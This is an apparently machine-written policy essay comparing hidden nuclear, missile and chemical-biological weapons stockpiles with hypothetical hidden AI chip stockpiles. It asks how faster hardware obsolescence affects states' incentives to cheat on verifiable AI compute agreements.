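# Covert AI Compute and Weapons Stockpiles: How Obsolescence Changes the Incentive to Cheat

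## Hidden stockpiles, fast breakout and steady covert buying

A hidden stockpile is a quantity of weapons, weapons material or equipment that a state keeps back when it declares its holdings under an international agreement. The best-known examples are nuclear, as when a government reports some of its plutonium and stores the rest where no inspector has been. More recently, researchers have asked whether states could make and check similar agreements about artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting AI chips, also called accelerators, which are the specialised processors used to train and run AI models. A state could hide these chips too, but newer chips outclass them within a few years, whereas plutonium stays useful for decades. This difference affects how much a state gains from hiding a stock and whether it would do better to cheat in some other way.

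The evidence on weapons comes from past cases of cheating on agreements. No AI treaty of this kind exists, so for AI chips we have only market data, evasion of export controls and modelled scenarios.

### Declaration, inspection and search

Most experience with checking such agreements comes from nuclear non-proliferation, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines as a model for AI. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit the declared sites, measure the material and compare it with the state's accounts. They also look for sites the state left out, largely by following up tips from national intelligence agencies. The matching objectives in the IAEA's safeguards glossary are to detect the removal of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites,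 and undeclared material or activity anywhere in the state.

Searching a whole country for undeclared facilities is much harder than checking a list of declared ones. Until the 1990s, inspectors mainly checked whether a state's declaration was correct and did little to establish whether it was complete. Baker found that this system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check completeness too, which led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that widens inspectors' powers. Baker knows of no major failure under the strengthened system, but few states are known to have tried to evade it, and his count would not include undiscovered violations.

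Inspectors count fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that sustains a nuclear explosion, because most countries find it the hardest part of a bomb to make (Samore, 2022, *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb*). The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

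Chips play a similar role in proposals for AI agreements. They are physical and countable, and both civilian and military developers need them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make the chips, so the supply chain is small enough to monitor. Covert data centres may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so any single site reveals less. Inspectors would locate the chips once, at the factory or through declarations and visits, and then monitor them with cameras or devices that report their location. The state would also account for enough of its chips' use that the unexplained chip-hours would be too few for a forbidden training run.

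*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, as the IAEA does. Verifiers would confirm that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules, and would separately establish that nobody has undeclared data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Much of the technology for this still needs development. Methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work, are closest to ready.

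The comparison with fissile material is imperfect. Chips that have finished training one model can start on another the next day, whereas a warhead ties up its plutonium. Inspectors would also interpret eight kilograms of plutonium in much the same way, but to assess a number of chips they would need to know how long the chips will run, since a small cluster can do in a year what a large one does in a month. AI agreements would therefore have to count computing power, or compute, over time.

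### Three ways to cheat

A state can prepare to cheat before an agreement begins by leaving part of its stock out of the first declaration. The risk of being caught is greatest then, because inspectors can compare the declaration with production records, purchase records and the testimony of people who handled the goods. Once the stock is in storage, it is much harder to notice because it needs no deliveries or factory. A complete baseline inventory is therefore very important. The Washington Institute made this argument about Iran, where it wanted inspectors to establish how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, the country had and where they were. Defectors could still reveal the stock for as long as anyone remembers where it is hidden. Otherwise, the next good chance of detection comes when the state uses the stock, which for chips requires a working data centre with a power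 supply and staff.

Breakout is a quick move from apparent compliance to a prohibited capability, before others can respond. The state can use plants or data centres that it has already declared, so it gives up most of its secrecy and relies on speed. Breakout time is the time between the decision to break out and having the capability. Published nuclear estimates usually cover a shorter period. Samore's version runs from the start of weapons-grade uranium production until there is enough for one device, which leaves out building the bomb. He expects inspectors to detect breakout at a monitored plant quickly. Detection opens a "window of vulnerability", when other states know about the effort and can still attack or impose sanctions without facing nuclear retaliation.

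Covert procurement means continuing to buy, divert or make the prohibited goods in secret. The state avoids one conspicuous act but accepts many small chances of exposure. If each year carried an independent 10 per cent risk of discovery, for example, the programme would have a 59 per cent chance of remaining undetected for five years and a 35 per cent chance for ten. In one form, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion, an operator removes small amounts from a declared inventory until they add up to a significant quantity. The operator may cover the loss by overstating how much material it has discarded, so inspectors look for accounts that fail to balance. A data centre operator could similarly report working chips as scrap.

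States that violated their non-proliferation commitments have so far chosen secrecy over speed. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2014), James Acton listed the six that the IAEA had found in violation: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria. All six had worked in secret, and none had openly seized declared material under inspection. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, US intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely do so in secret, at undeclared facilities. Acton's list includes only states that were caught, so it can't show how often secrecy succeeds, but it suggests that governments find breakout unattractive while inspectors are watching.

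A state can combine these methods. The Washington Institute described a route in which Iran would enrich uranium to a low level at a known plant and finish enriching it at a small secret one. A state with hidden chips could likewise add them to its declared data centres on the day it broke out. Samore also describes "creep out", in which a state expands its capability openly, in small steps, while inspectors watch. This approach relies on other governments' reluctance to react.

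### How a stock loses its value

How much a cheater gains from any of these strategies depends on how long the goods stay useful. Attrition, the share of the stock that physically fails each year, matters more for chips than for plutonium.

Hardware can also lose value through relative obsolescence, when it works as before but others now have more of it or better. In AI this happens fast. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a data collection from a research group that follows the industry. At that pace, a state's hidden cluster that matched the largest in the world would have about one-eleventh of the record capacity after two years. Production figures also suggest rapid obsolescence. Analysts count mixed hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give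 the same computing power. Epoch AI reported in November that the manufacturer Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of a single product family, the TPU, in the third quarter of 2026. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s equals less than five days of those shipments.

Hardware can also become unfit for its task, regardless of what anyone else owns. A chip may have too little memory for the models its owner now wants to train, or its maker may stop updating the software the chip needs. This can happen even to a perfectly preserved chip, because the change is in its task or in the things it depends on.

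Whether relative obsolescence hurts a cheater depends on what the stock is for. A stock has threshold value if it is enough for a fixed task, such as making one bomb or training one model with a particular dangerous ability. Its relative value depends on how it compares with a rival's holdings. A first nuclear weapon has mostly threshold value. Samore judges that even a small Iranian force would be a powerful deterrent, and other states' far larger arsenals do not cancel that. In a contest to own the best AI model, relative value matters because anyone's advance can move the frontier, meaning the most capable models or the largest computing resources at a given date.

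The claim that AI chips age quickly, and so are less worth hoarding than plutonium, is plausible for a state that wants to match the frontier. Its hidden chips lose value relative to rivals' newer ones, so it has reason either to use them early, which favours breakout, or to keep replacing them, which requires covert procurement and brings a new risk of exposure every year. But if a state wants only one model of a known kind, rivals' newer chips don't make its stockpile less useful; only chip failure or unsuitability for the task does. The claim therefore depends heavily on how much compute a dangerous model needs, and on whether a plausible hidden stockpile could supply it.

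### From chips to training time

Developers measure the work of training a model in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The time that a training run takes follows from a short formula:

**training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)**

Speed here is the chip's peak rate, and utilisation is the fraction of that peak which the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of them perform 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Smaller stocks take proportionately longer:

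| H100s at 40% utilisation | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 58 days | 579 days |
| 25,000 | 12 days | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

These times resemble the "conversion times" that the IAEA uses to decide how often to inspect. It estimates 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb components, and 3 to 12 months if the state starts from low-enriched uranium. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built its facilities and tested its processes. The formula likewise assumes a finished cluster with its network, power, data and code in place, but a hoarder with chips in crates has none of these yet.

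The same arithmetic shows how exact compute accounting would have to be. A run of 10^26 operations uses about 69 million H100-hours. A country that declared one million H100s would have to account for nearly 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, and the forbidden run would use about 0.8 per cent of them.

Lawmakers have already used round numbers of this size as thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) records that the European Union's AI Act places requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and that the US AI Diffusion Framework, which Washington has since abandoned, set its threshold at 10^26. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).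 In theory, then, 100,000 H100s, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022, could have trained most of the 2026 Claude models in a month each. The hoarder would also need Anthropic's methods, which the company does not publish in full, and compute for the experiments that precede a successful run.

The disclosure started an argument about this point on an internet forum. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, answered that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He suggested that one of Anthropic's strongest models might have needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods discovered since might cut that to a third. Those numbers are an outsider's guesses, but they would bring the training time for even that model back to about 29 days on 100,000 H100s.

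Algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that let the same chips produce a more capable model, thus helps the hoarder reach a given threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, after a year the 29-day run would take five days on the same 100,000 chips, or 29 days on about 17,000. The hoarder benefits only if it learns the new methods or finds its own.

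A limit written in operations becomes outdated for the same reason. Baker and colleagues warn that a verified cap on operations may still fail to address the danger behind it, and the *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects states to keep revising which chips count as AI compute. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulators lower their threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). A hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s would reach the lower figure in two months.

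A model can also become less dangerous over time. A model that finds software flaws is a serious threat while those flaws are open, but a lesser one after defenders have used newer models to repair them. Some of what looks like threshold value in AI is therefore relative value, and a hoarder would have to estimate how much before deciding whether to wait.

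## Stockpiles that last: North Korean plutonium and Iraqi missiles

A state that hides plutonium can put off the decision to use it for decades with little loss. North Korea, the best-known case, joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect only in April 1992. The next month it declared its nuclear material, including about 90 grams of plutonium that it said it had separated in a single campaign in 1990, from fuel used in its small reactor at Yongbyon. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made, is 8 kilograms, about ninety times what North Korea declared.

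### North Korea's undeclared plutonium

Inspectors took samples at the Radiochemical Laboratory, the nearly finished plant where North Korea had separated the plutonium and stored the waste. Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the element with different atomic weights, and their proportions depend on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. Plutonium and waste from one batch of fuel should therefore match. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium and waste did not match each other or the history that North Korea had given for the fuel. Some of the waste implied plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the declared plutonium implied waste that it had not shown to the IAEA.

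Inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium was missing. In January 1993 IAEA officials told North Korea that they could not rule out an additional amount of "grams or kilograms". They asked to visit two sites they believed held nuclear waste, where further samples might have settled the matter. One was a building under military control. Inspectors had briefly seen its above-ground storey in September 1992, and the agency later learned that it also had an underground level. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and non-nuclear and objecting that the agency had relied on information from a third party. On 12 March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance.

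US intelligence agencies judged during the 1990s that North Korea had probably separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The IAEA never confirmed an amount. It had another chance to do so in 1994, when North Korea unloaded the reactor, because the used fuel could have shown whether the operators had secretly replaced some of it earlier. That May, IAEA head Hans Blix told the United Nations that his inspectors had been unable to take proper samples, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994). Evidence of past production can therefore disappear while the plutonium remains.

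Ten years after North Korea's declaration, the IAEA was still trying to verify it, and warned North Korea that restarting its frozen plants would make this much harder. A few kilograms of plutonium still mattered because they could determine whether North Korea had a bomb at all. That changed in 2003, when North Korea left the treaty and began to separate plutonium from the fuel it had unloaded in 1994. Its own production made any older hidden plutonium a small part of a growing stock, and so less important, which the thousands of warheads in the US arsenal had not done.

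### How plutonium and weapon cores age

The half-life of a radioactive material is the time in which half of its atoms decay. After *t* years, the fraction that remains is 2^(−*t* ÷ half-life). The two main bomb materials lose almost nothing over a human lifetime, unlike tritium, a form of hydrogen that many modern warheads also use:

| Material | Half-life | Left after 10 years | Left after 30 years | Left after 50 years |
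|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 704 million years | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,100 years | 99.97% | 99.91% | 99.86% |
| Tritium | 12.3 years | 57% | 18% | 6% |

Over fifty years, radioactive decay would remove about 12 grams from 8 kilograms of plutonium-239, and about a milligram from the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in a stock of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA defines each of these amounts as a significant quantity.

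Decay damages the metal's structure more than it reduces its quantity. When a plutonium nucleus decays, it emits a helium nucleus and recoils. The recoil knocks neighbouring atoms out of place, and the helium collects in the metal. This matters in a finished weapon, where explosives have to compress the plutonium core, called a pit, precisely. The United States has studied the problem closely because it stopped making pits in large numbers in 1989 and has kept its old ones.

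In 2006 JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, reviewed work by the two main weapons laboratories. It concluded that plutonium ageing would not limit the life of most types of primary, the first stage of a nuclear weapon, which contains the pit, to less than 100 years. The laboratories had proposed or were already applying remedies for the other types. Two years later the secretaries of energy and defence gave 85 to 100 years as the best estimate of minimum pit life, depending on the warhead, according to Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores*.

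JASON was more cautious in a 2019 letter. It saw no impending problem but thought that the laboratories had given ageing too little priority. It warned that computer models might be unreliable for pits older than those used to check them. It also urged the government to resume making pits as soon as possible, because some existing pits would reach the age of eighty even on a favourable schedule. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US warheads, later sent the letter to Congress and endorsed its findings (NNSA, 2020).

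The latest review, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), is more reassuring. Tests before 2010 had found no deterioration that mattered for a weapon, partly because some of the displaced atoms settle back into place. Researchers have since detected gradual changes, but JASON judged that these do not cast doubt on the weapons' current performance. The published summary does not give a new estimate of lifetime in years. Liang (2026) reports in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* that the government has withheld the full study, and adds that the findings may weaken the case for resuming large-scale pit production.

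The dispute is over whether pits stay reliable for many decades or for a century, and the standard for reliability is demanding. JASON considers a pit's life over when ageing has used up too much of the safety margin in that weapon's performance. A government that wanted one crude bomb might accept more doubt, or it could melt and recast the plutonium if it had a suitable plant. But these results come from well-kept American weapons whose designs have a long test record, and plutonium in a badly built hiding place could corrode much sooner.

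Other parts of a warhead wear out faster than the pit. Many designs use a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, tritium and deuterium, to increase the yield of the primary. The tritium decays by about 5.5 per cent a year, so the owner must regularly make more in a reactor or buy it. Simple designs do without tritium but may have other short-lived parts. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki, for example, used a neutron source containing polonium-210, which has a half-life of 138 days. The NNSA's announcement of the 2006 findings, *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006), also listed ageing explosives, corrosion and newly discovered defects as reasons to refurbish warheads. A hoarder could avoid this work by storing the plutonium alone, but would then need more time to produce a weapon.

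### The search for Iraq's Scuds

Iraq's hidden missiles were less durable than plutonium but easier to count. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to supervise their destruction. Iraq's long-range force consisted mainly of Scud-B missiles from the Soviet Union, many of which Iraqi engineers had altered to fly farther. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) contains an account of all 819 imported missiles, based on Iraq's declarations:

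| What happened to the missiles | Number |
|---|---|
| Training and other use before 1980 | 8 |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–88 | 516 |
| Used in tests and experiments, 1985–90 | 69 |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 |
| Destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision, July 1991 | 48 |
| Destroyed by Iraq in secret, July and October 1991 | 85 |
| **Total** | **819** |

By these figures, Iraq had 133 imported missiles left when the Gulf War ended. It handed over 48 and hid the other 85, nearly two-thirds. UNSCOM concluded by the end of 1991 that Iraq had not declared everything, and Iraq admitted this in March 1992. By then it had destroyed the hidden missiles without telling the inspectors.

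Iraq at first kept the missiles so that it could rebuild its missile force later, according to the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) by the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. It gave them up in the hope of a quick end to sanctions. Almost the whole hidden force therefore lasted about six months, from the UN order in April to the last round of destruction in October. Two missiles that engineers wanted to copy survived until December at the latest.

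Because Iraq had destroyed the missiles in secret, UNSCOM had to reconstruct what happened from scrap and paperwork. Inspectors knew what to look for from Soviet delivery data, which included the engines' serial numbers. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, fled the country. Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents and admitted it had hidden more than it had previously acknowledged. In 1996 and 1997 inspectors dug up the remains and identified engines from 83 of the 85 missiles. In November 1997 UNSCOM's commissioners accepted that 817 of the 819 imported missiles had been effectively accounted for.

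Doubts remained about seven missiles that Iraq had built itself, about 50 warheads and more than 500 tonnes of propellant. Iraq said it had destroyed all of these but could not prove it. Outside estimates of how many missiles Iraq still had, some of which the US Department of Defense later collected, had varied widely. In 1992 the director of the CIA thought that Iraq might still have "perhaps hundreds" of missiles, his successor put the number at 100 to 200, and in 1996 an Iraqi general who had defected believed it was about 40.

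In June 1998 Iraq argued that the missing propellant was too old to matter. It said the fuel keeps for only seven years and the oxidiser, the chemical that makes it burn, for ten. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC (2003), judged that the propellant would still be usable. It also reopened part of the earlier missile count. Iraq had listed 14 Scuds as targets in trials of a missile interceptor, and UNMOVIC found it hard to believe that Iraq would have used such valuable weapons that way. Two weeks before the invasion, UNMOVIC still could not rule out that Iraq had kept some Scuds.

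The Iraq Survey Group found no Scuds and concluded that Iraq had had none after 1991. It based this conclusion on interviews with former officials, visits to supposed hiding places and an Iraqi document that tracked each missile by serial number. Iraq had apparently never given this document to the UN. Instead, it had compiled its official declaration from the memories of more than 100 soldiers and other witnesses, a method prone to error. Even with the serial numbers, the Group could not complete the record for two missiles. One former minister remained convinced that two to four missiles had survived, but he had inferred this from how irritated Saddam's son Qusay became when asked about the subject.

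Doubt about Iraq's Scuds lasted thirteen years, although Iraq had probably destroyed the last one in the first year. The missiles' durability made this doubt harder to remove. If Scuds had fallen apart after three years, inspectors could have ended their search in 1994 even without finding the remains. Because a Scud might still fly, they had to keep asking for proof, much of which Iraq had destroyed. Secretly destroying a durable stockpile can damage a government's later credibility almost as much as keeping it.

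### Keeping a missile in service

Some missiles last much longer than Iraq's Scuds did. The US Air Force first deployed the Minuteman III, a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile, in 1970 and planned to keep it for ten years. It has served for more than fifty, according to *ICBM Modernization* (2025), a study by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Air Force has extended the missile's life several times by upgrading its guidance, propulsion and safety systems, according to Army Recognition's *Modernized Minuteman III nuclear missiles to remain backbone of US strike force*.

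Delays to its replacement, Sentinel, may keep the Minuteman III in use until 2050. That would be 14 years longer than the Air Force had planned, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026), and would bring the missile's service life to at least 75 years. The difficulties in maintaining it are mostly with small parts. Military Times' *US Air Force may keep Minuteman III nukes operating until 2050* (2025) describes ageing diodes, resistors and capacitors, and a shrinking supply of spares. The Air Force also uses up parts by launching several unarmed missiles a year to check that they still work.

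A government could not do most of this in secret. The Minuteman III has 450 silos, crews on permanent duty, contractors and a public budget. Flight tests are especially hard to hide. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union tracked each other's test launches by radar to check compliance with their treaties. A hoarder could leave its missiles untested and keep extra ones to make up for those that fail. It might also renew only the parts that spoil. Until at least the end of 2001, Iraq kept a hidden capability to make propellant useful only for Scuds, according to early Iraq Survey Group findings in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. But that requires chemicals, equipment and staff, so the hoarder would have to return to covert procurement and risk exposure each time.

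### The value of being able to wait

A durable stockpile lets a state put off deciding whether it will ever break out of an agreement. The state can hide plutonium when the agreement begins, comply with the rules for twenty years and still have the material if relations with its neighbours collapse. This makes the stock a kind of insurance that adds little expense or risk after the start.

A store of plutonium can also be tiny, since eight kilograms would fill about half a litre. In North Korea, inspectors discovered the discrepancy from traces of production and never found a store. Iraq's 85 missiles were much bulkier, at about eleven metres each, and a foreign supplier had records of every one. Even so, they came to light through UNSCOM's count and Iraq's own admission, not because inspectors found them in their hiding places. The comparison suggests that the best goods to hoard are small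 and made at home, and need no maintenance. Few things other than fissile material meet all three conditions.

A hidden bomb keeps its threshold value however many warheads rivals build, although a larger rival arsenal may discourage the hoarder from using it. Missiles keep theirs only as long as they can reach their targets. During Iraq's war with Iran, its standard Scuds worked as designed, but their range of about 300 kilometres was too short to reach Tehran. In 1987 Iraqi engineers rebuilt them into a version with a range of 650 kilometres and a smaller payload. At first they used up three Scuds to make each new missile, but they soon needed only one.

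Better missile defences can make an old missile obsolete in a similar way. Suppose that a defence has the same independent chance of stopping each missile. If that chance is *p* and the hoarder fires *n* missiles, at least one gets through with probability 1 − *p*^*n*. For two missiles, ten, and the 85 that Iraq hid, this gives:

| Missiles fired | Defence stops 50% | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 99% |
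|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 19% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 10% |
| 85 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 57% |

The calculation assumes that every missile works and leaves out the possibility that a large attack uses up the defender's interceptors, which would favour the hoarder. Still, it shows that a defence can remove most of the value of a handful of missiles long before it does the same to a large force. One missile that gets through may be enough to deter an attack if it carries a nuclear warhead, but it would do limited damage with ordinary explosives.

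The hoarder also has trouble estimating *p*. Analysts still disagree about how many Scuds American Patriot interceptors stopped in 1991, and a state with secret missiles can't test them against a rival's newest defences. It also has to guess how those defences will develop while the missiles are in storage. Designers of declared missiles face the same uncertainty but can respond openly. The US Air Force, for example, expects Sentinel's modular design to make the missile easier to adapt to new threats. Hidden plutonium gives its owner more choices, because the owner can wait to see which defences other states build before deciding whether to put a bomb on a missile, an aircraft or a ship.

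## Stockpiles that spoil: Iraqi nerve agent and Soviet biological weapons

Some chemical and biological weapons lose their effect in storage, sometimes within weeks. A government that wants a secret stock of them has to keep replacing it. It can instead maintain factories, equipment and specialists, and start production when it expects a war. The Soviet Union prepared for war partly in this way, and Iraq appears to have done something similar after 1991. If spoilage was the reason, these cases would be the closest precedent for the argument that ageing discourages states from hoarding AI chips.

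### What remained of Iraq's chemical weapons

Iraq began its chemical weapons programme in the late 1960s and used the weapons extensively against Iran in the 1980s. Its two main types of agent were nerve agents such as sarin, which stop the body from controlling its muscles, and mustard agent, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs. Nerve agents usually spoil quickly, but mustard agent can last for decades.

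Iraq discovered during its war with Iran that its nerve agents deteriorated after a couple of weeks in storage, according to *Iraq's Real Weapons Threat* (2003), a newspaper article by Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM from 1991 to 1997. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* (2004) reports that large quantities of nerve agent that UNSCOM found in Iraqi stores had lost most of their lethality by 1991 and were unfit for warfare. It suggests that US intelligence agencies later overestimated Iraq's chemical weapons partly because they did not allow for this decay.

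In 1998, Iraq told UNSCOM that inspectors did not need to account for every munition, because any agent still inside would have decayed and become harmless. UNSCOM then tested four artillery shells and found mustard of the highest quality, which it said could be stored "for decades" without deteriorating. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the Iraq war, records this exchange in *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*. In February 2003, inspectors drilled into ten more mustard shells at a former chemical weapons site. UNMOVIC's *A summary of Iraq's chemical and biological munitions* (2004) describes the contents as high-purity mustard. Iraq had made its mustard shells between 1981 and 1990, so these were at least twelve years old.

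After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group examined 53 more chemical munitions that soldiers and informants had recovered between May and July 2004. All of them appeared to date from before the 1991 war, and most were in poor condition:

| Who examined them | Munitions | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM, reported in 1998 | 4 mustard shells | Mustard of the highest quality |
| UNMOVIC, February 2003 | 10 mustard shells | High-purity mustard |
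| Iraq Survey Group, May 2004 | 11 mustard shells | Residue or traces in some |
| Iraq Survey Group, May 2004 | 1 sarin shell | 40 per cent sarin |
| Iraq Survey Group, June–July 2004 | 41 rockets | Mostly damaged or empty, with traces of nerve agent in a few |

Ten of the later mustard shells had ruptured parts, and the Group thought that either Iraq had tried to destroy them or looters had tried to drain them. Their poor condition is therefore not evidence that mustard spoils. The sarin shell, which insurgents had turned into a roadside bomb, was a rare experimental type that the Group thought might last longer than ordinary ones, so it is not a guide to how long most sarin shells keep. How long a chemical weapon keeps depends on the agent, the design and how the weapon has been treated.

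By 2006 coalition forces had recovered about 500 munitions containing degraded mustard or sarin, according to a declassified summary reproduced by National Review. More sarin weapons were likely to be found, according to a British assessment quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, but there was no way to estimate how many. These weapons were probably left over by accident rather than kept as a hidden reserve. The Iraq Survey Group was told that troops had mixed chemical shells with ordinary ones when moving them towards the front, and had then lost track of them. Iraq's own demolition work in 1991 was also careless, and eight bombs survived the explosions at one firing range.

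The largest open question concerned 550 mustard shells, less than one per cent of the 68,000 that Iraq said it had produced. UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998) still listed them among the priority issues. One Iraqi official told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq had kept them for future use, but the Group could not confirm this. Because mustard agent lasts, inspectors had to keep asking about the missing shells, as they did about the missing Scuds.

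### What Iraq kept instead

Iraqi officials later admitted that they had held back some weapons for about two months after the UN's disarmament order of April 1991, because they thought Iraq's existence was under threat. In early July Hussein Kamel ordered them destroyed, according to Iraqi statements in UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003).

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign that it ever resumed production. Its 2004 report is often called the Duelfer report, after the Group's leader, Charles Duelfer. According to the key findings under *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam Hussein intended to rebuild his chemical weapons once sanctions ended and the economy recovered. He had no written plan for this and no separate group of planners, so his deputies inferred his aim from long acquaintance and occasional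 firm remarks.

This evidence of intent comes largely from interviews with captured officials, many of whom feared prosecution and tended to blame people who were dead or had fled. The evidence about factories and staff is more solid, but harder to interpret. From the mid-1990s Iraq built new chemical plants, employed experienced people from the old weapons programme and expanded its domestic chemical production. The Group could not determine whether Iraq meant any of this to support future weapons, and sanctions also gave Iraq ordinary reasons to make its own chemicals.

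Whatever its purpose, the industry gave Iraq some ability to start making chemical weapons again. The Group estimated that in 2003 Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard within three to six months. A former Iraqi expert estimated that nerve agent would take up to two years, and only if Iraq could import the necessary ingredients. To satisfy UN inspectors, Iraq also set up a national system for tracking equipment with both civilian and military uses. This had the unintended effect that the government could have used the system to find that equipment if it wanted to make weapons.

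Iraq took a different approach to biological weapons. It destroyed its bombs and warheads but disguised its main production plant, Al Hakam, as a civilian factory and greatly expanded it from 1992 to 1994. By early 1995, UNSCOM had gathered enough evidence to force an admission that July. The Group judged that Iraq, with its economy in ruins, abandoned the programme later that year because discovery would have damaged its chances of getting sanctions lifted. The plant was destroyed in 1996. An official kept some of the organisms needed to start new cultures until the Group recovered them in 2003.

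A state that relies on skills and factories instead of a stockpile still faces decay, though usually a slower kind. After 1991 Saddam wanted to keep his nuclear scientists' knowledge, so the government moved many of them to related jobs, stopped them from leaving and later raised their pay. The Iraq Survey Group nevertheless found that Iraq's ability to rebuild the nuclear programme declined steadily. Worn-out machinery, missing spare parts and the loss of foreign training had similar effects in biology and chemistry.

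### Soviet factories in reserve

The Soviet Union had a much larger programme and far more time to plan. The Biological Weapons Convention, which it signed in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for on-site inspection. Britain had proposed inspections, but Soviet and American negotiators removed them. Milton Leitenberg, who wrote a 2012 history of the Soviet programme with Raymond Zilinskas, told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention.

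The expanded programme had 40 to 50 research and production sites. At least seven or eight of them were "mobilization capacity" plants, which the government held in reserve for a major war with the United States. Together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of receiving the order. Ken Alibek directed one of these plants, and his memoir, *Biohazard*, includes a map that marks "reserve mobilization" facilities to be activated in wartime.

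Alibek's plant was at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Workers began building it in 1982 behind a civilian biotechnology factory called Progress, which supplied it with heat and electricity and gave it a cover story. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) counts it as one of six mothballed plants belonging to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that the Ministry of Defence funded. Leitenberg's higher figure covers the whole programme. Stepnogorsk specialised in anthrax and never ran at full capacity because the expected war never came.

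The "mothballed" plant at Stepnogorsk was a busy research centre. The Soviet Union spent heavily on it, though it made little of what it was designed to produce. Its staff grew from 350 in 1984 to about 800 in 1991, including 100 researchers. The staff developed and tested production methods, so that people who knew how to run the plant would be available when the order came. They also worked on civilian products such as vaccines and herbicides.

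The Soviet Union kept a stockpile of biological weapons as well as factories. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents as weapons, but the stockpile still consisted of traditional, genetically unmodified bacteria and viruses, so it lagged behind laboratory research. Leaders were also prepared to give up the stockpile first. Politburo discussions that began in November 1986 included a proposal to destroy it and keep the rest of the programme, though destruction apparently started only in late 1989.

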